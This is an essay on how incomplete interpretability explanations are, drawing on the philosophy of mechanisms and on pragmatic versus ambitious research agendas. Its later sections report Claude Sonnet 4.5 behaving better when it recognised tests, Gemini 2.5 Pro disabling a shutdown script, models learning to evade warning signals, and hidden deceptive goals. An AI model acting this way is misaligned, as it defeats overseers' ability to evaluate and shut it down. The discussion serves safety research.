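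A model can also give the published answer without discovering it. Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised the findings for at least one of the six tasks, and it could infer others from superficial cues. A newer model might have the same problem, since its training data may include the same papers. Comparing only the final explanations does not show whether an agent learned a head's role by experiment, recalled it, or guessed.

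The matching procedure also makes it easier to guess correctly. Each of the agent's investigations ends with a description of the component, which the judge matches to one of the published explanations. The year-comparison circuit has only two groups of components, so random choices would be right about half the time. If the evidence is too weak to support any label, "unknown" might be the most accurate answer, but it would count as correct only if the judge happened to match it to the right group.

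To reduce the dependence on published accounts, Haklay and colleagues propose a score based on whether components are functionally interchangeable, which requires no human explanation as a reference. They describe it as a first step that doesn't solve all the problems they found. Interchangeability shows only that two components do the same job, so researchers still need other tests to check whether the label describes that job correctly.

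## Arguments over what an incomplete account can explain

A label such as "name mover" can predict a head's behaviour well without explaining how the head works. Philosophers of science studied this kind of incompleteness in biology and neuroscience long before anyone looked for circuits in language models.

### Sketches, schemas and complete descriptions

*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting state to an end state. Ion channels are entities, and opening is one of their activities. If a mechanism is written as A → B → C, the arrows stand for activities, and a complete description accounts for every arrow.

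Each field has a level at which its explanations "bottom out", so a complete description doesn't have to reach the smallest particles. Molecular biologists, for example, usually stop at molecules and ions and leave quantum mechanics to other fields.

A *mechanism schema* is an abstract description whose missing details researchers know how to fill in. For example, "DNA → RNA → protein" omits almost everything, but a biologist can supply the rest. A *mechanism sketch* can look just as sparse, but it contains steps that nobody can fill in yet, so the amount of detail in a diagram doesn't show which of the two it is.

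Two early diagrams of how cells make proteins show why a visible gap can be useful. In 1953, the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew where the energy comes from and where the cell assembles the protein, but nothing in his diagram put the amino acids in order. In 1954, James Watson proposed that RNA orders them with holes of different shapes, and that each amino acid falls into the hole that fits it. The proposal was plausible but wrong. The RNA in ribosomes, where cells assemble proteins, turned out to be too similar across species to produce such different proteins. Watson's diagram had filled the gap with a step that doesn't exist, while the steps in Zamecnik's incomplete diagram were largely right.

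Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, separates the completeness of an account from its accuracy. A *how-possibly* model describes parts that could produce a behaviour, and a *how-actually* model describes the parts that do. His main example is Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 equations for the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre. These predict many features of the pulse, but Hodgkin and Huxley denied that the equations explained it, because they didn't know why the membrane's conductance changes. Researchers later traced these changes to ion channels. Some pruned circuits in weight-sparse transformers are how-possibly models, since they reach the right answer by a shortcut that the intact model doesn't rely on.

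### Filler terms and "inhibits the subject"

Some diagrams mark their gaps with black boxes or question marks. Craver worries more about *filler terms*, words that name a step without saying how it works. His examples include "activate", "inhibit", "encode", "process" and "represent", all of which are common in interpretability research. A filler term is harmless if everyone remembers that it is a placeholder, or if somebody can replace it with an operation the field already understands. Otherwise, Craver writes, it gives "only an illusion of understanding".

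The label "inhibits the subject" describes the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. We can try replacing the label's words to find out how much of it is filler.

"Inhibits" can be partly replaced with a description of ordinary transformer operations. Patching experiments indicate that the S-inhibition heads' output changes the name movers' queries, which then match the key at "John" less well. But "inhibits" is still a filler term for two steps, because Wang and colleagues could not say why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" or exactly how their output encodes a position.

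The label's use of "the subject" is a less obvious problem. In the original test sentences, the subject is always the name that occurs twice. But the model made many more mistakes when the researchers added a second mention of the recipient, even though the giver was still the subject of the last clause. This suggests that the circuit responds to repetition rather than grammatical role. "Steers attention away from the repeated name" would be a better label, although it leaves the same steps unexplained.

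Networks have one advantage over cells in that every operation in a network is known arithmetic, whereas biologists often don't know what a cell's smallest relevant parts do. A full trace of a network's operations leaves out no steps. The gaps in circuit descriptions are at a higher level, where nobody can say what thousands of operations accomplish together.

### Whether more detail makes an explanation better

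According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies holding that every added detail makes an account better. Critics have attributed this view to him, and it might seem to follow from the idea that gaps make an account worse. In his 2006 paper, he had already called an ideally complete description unwieldy and useless to human readers. He holds that which details are relevant depends on the question being asked, but that once the question is fixed, their relevance is an objective fact.

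Defenders of this position have since made it more precise by treating what needs explaining as a contrast. In the indirect-object task, why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John" is a different question from why it predicts "Mary" rather than "the". The margin between the two names' logits measures only the first contrast. Parts that make the model predict a name at all raise both logits, so they hardly change the margin. A circuit that omits these parts can still explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but it has a serious gap as an explanation of why the model prefers "Mary" to "the".

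Leaving out detail can also make a statement more informative. The statement "If any name occurs twice, the model avoids it" covers far more prompts than the same statement about "John" alone.

Researchers can't excuse every omission by narrowing the question. Craver requires an explanation to cover the whole phenomenon, including when it fails and how it changes in unusual circumstances. By this standard, a circuit that reproduces a model's successes but few of its errors explains only part of how the model does the task.

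### Locating a part and explaining a mechanism

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, argue that many interpretability studies treat finding a part as explaining a mechanism. Researchers might show that a neuron affects a behaviour without explaining what the neuron does, or map a circuit without breaking it down into steps. The paper cites work on the indirect-object circuit as a good example of describing the steps. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues don't count how many studies make the mistake, so they support the distinction better than the claim that the mistake is common.

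The best evidence from Vilas and colleagues is a case in which the location of information was a poor guide to where to edit it. Researchers had found that certain middle MLP layers in a GPT model carry factual information, but later work found that this doesn't mean editing those layers is an effective way to change the facts. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the layers do something other than what researchers had assumed, and that spelling out each step might have exposed the error.

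One recommended strategy comes from cognitive neuroscience. Researchers study a system at three levels: what it does and why, which algorithm it uses, and how its parts carry out that algorithm. They use the findings at each level to guide the search at the others. For example, neuroscientists had long known where the brain processes speech, but they understood those areas much better after someone proposed which computational steps to look for.

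Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, set a more demanding goal. They argue that safety requires a "holistic" understanding of how a trained system's parts work together, because nobody can test a system on every input it might receive. In their example, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the influential parts of an image would identify the label but not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers found the reason in neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

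The example shows that looking inside a model can explain a failure that ordinary testing would not have predicted. But the researchers only had to describe one group of CLIP's neurons to find it, so the case is better evidence for partial accounts than for the need for holistic ones.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* questions whether a network has a single correct description to complete. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without treating any one level as the real one, and the paper recommends judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, a description in terms of attention heads can be complete for one purpose even if nobody has explained how the heads work internally. Combining descriptions at different levels doesn't guarantee full coverage, though, because they could all omit the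 same mechanism.

### Partial understanding judged by its uses

Researchers also disagree on the practical question of how much effort the remaining gaps deserve. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had turned away from complete reverse engineering. The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of future AI, measures progress on a *proxy task* that today's models make possible, and tries the simplest methods first.

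One of their examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent, because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the original result was misleading.

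The team's experience with sparse autoencoders supported this view. They spent much of 2024 on the method, partly on reducing reconstruction error, but couldn't say what a lower, nonzero error would let anyone do. They learned more by testing predictions. For instance, they expected classifiers built on sparse features to perform better on unfamiliar data, which proved largely false. The features were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether the model can recall facts about a person.

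In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the aim of fully understanding networks. Gao worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers but presents the essay as a personal opinion. He compares partial methods to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, which gives little information per attempt and can mislead, whereas a proper debugger can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

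Gao agrees that research needs measurable feedback, but he wants to measure the explanation itself. His tests include causal scrubbing and one that replaces a model's activations with values predicted from the written explanations, then checks whether the model still performs well. He reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones for now. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

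The two positions overlap. Nanda and colleagues regard ambitious work as one of several reasonable bets, and their own method depends on some understanding of the model. Subtracting a direction might change a model's behaviour through side effects unrelated to recognising tests. They call ruling this out a core difficulty, and success on the proxy task isn't enough to do it.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later blog post, doubts that researchers can pursue both standards at once. It argues that interpretability methods take extra effort but have to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals, so work survives if it improves the metric, whether or not it improves understanding. Nanda and colleagues' partial answer is that a proxy task can test an explanation's prediction. But one of their own cases supports the blog post's worry. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a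 script that would shut it down, they read its written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. The model always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, so the explanation passed its test without anyone looking inside the network.

Commenters on Gao's essay raised a different objection to the pragmatic approach. If developers train a model to lower some warning signal, the model may learn to stop triggering the signal without the problem going away. One commenter thinks a deeper understanding would be harder to evade and would help developers fix the underlying cause. Nobody has yet shown this for a large model.

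### Why a partial account cannot prove absence

If researchers change one part of a model, with good controls, and the answer changes, they can conclude that the part contributes to the behaviour on that prompt. Finding ten more contributing parts later would not overturn that conclusion, so researchers can draw it while most of the network is still unexplained.

The claim that nothing else contributes is much broader, because it covers every other part, every combination of parts and every prompt in question. One overlooked backup head makes it false, and tests that remove one part at a time can easily miss such a head.

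The claim that a model lacks a harmful mechanism has the same form. Describing a circuit that makes a model answer honestly about its work provides evidence of a mechanism for honesty, but the part of the model left out of the description could contain a separate mechanism for deception that acts only on other prompts. This inference can easily go wrong even for behaviour. In the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a measured rate of 0 per cent did not mean that the tendency was absent. A rate of zero after the intervention would not have proved it absent either, because subtracting the direction only partly solved the problem.

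A commenter on Gao's essay uses this point against the ambitious aim. No person can hold all the details of a large model in mind, so perhaps it is enough to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. But a fully reliable answer would require an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, and that argument would involve the whole model. The commenter once hoped that heuristic arguments could replace proofs for this purpose, but now thinks that backups and heads that work against the right answer make this approach hard in practice.

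The objection is sound for questions such as "Will this model ever deceive its users?" but doesn't apply to "Does this part contribute to the answer?", which doesn't depend on the rest of the model in the same way. The objection also applies to pragmatic methods at least as much as to ambitious ones. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* reports that Nanda sees no realistic way for interpretability to provide the "robust guarantees" that some people want.

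Some claims that a network doesn't do something require very little understanding of how it works. For example, the architecture of a standard language model prevents attention heads from reading later positions in the text, whatever their weights are. A worst-case bound on what the unexplained parts can do could also support such a claim, but these bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large networks.

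More often, researchers search for a mechanism and don't find it. How much this shows depends on how often the search would succeed if the mechanism existed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that a search finds such goals 60 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hidden goal falls to

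(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4.3 per cent

If the search succeeded 95 per cent of the time, it would fall to about 0.6 per cent. A partial account can therefore provide evidence of absence if somebody has measured how much it misses.

Repeating the search helps only if its failures are random. According to Rob Wiblin's summary of a 2025 interview, Nanda thinks that picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would be useful alongside other techniques. If the method can detect a concept but misses it one time in ten, and the misses are independent, five attempts will all fail only once in 100,000 cases. If the concept is among the 10 per cent that the method can't represent, every attempt will fail. An error node might show that something is missing, but not whether it is harmful.

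Researchers can estimate a method's success rate by planting a mechanism and asking others to find it. Nanda and colleagues describe an exercise in which one group trained a model to have a hidden goal and other researchers tried to uncover it. A success rate measured this way applies most directly to goals like the planted ones. A goal that developed during ordinary training might take a different form and be harder to find.
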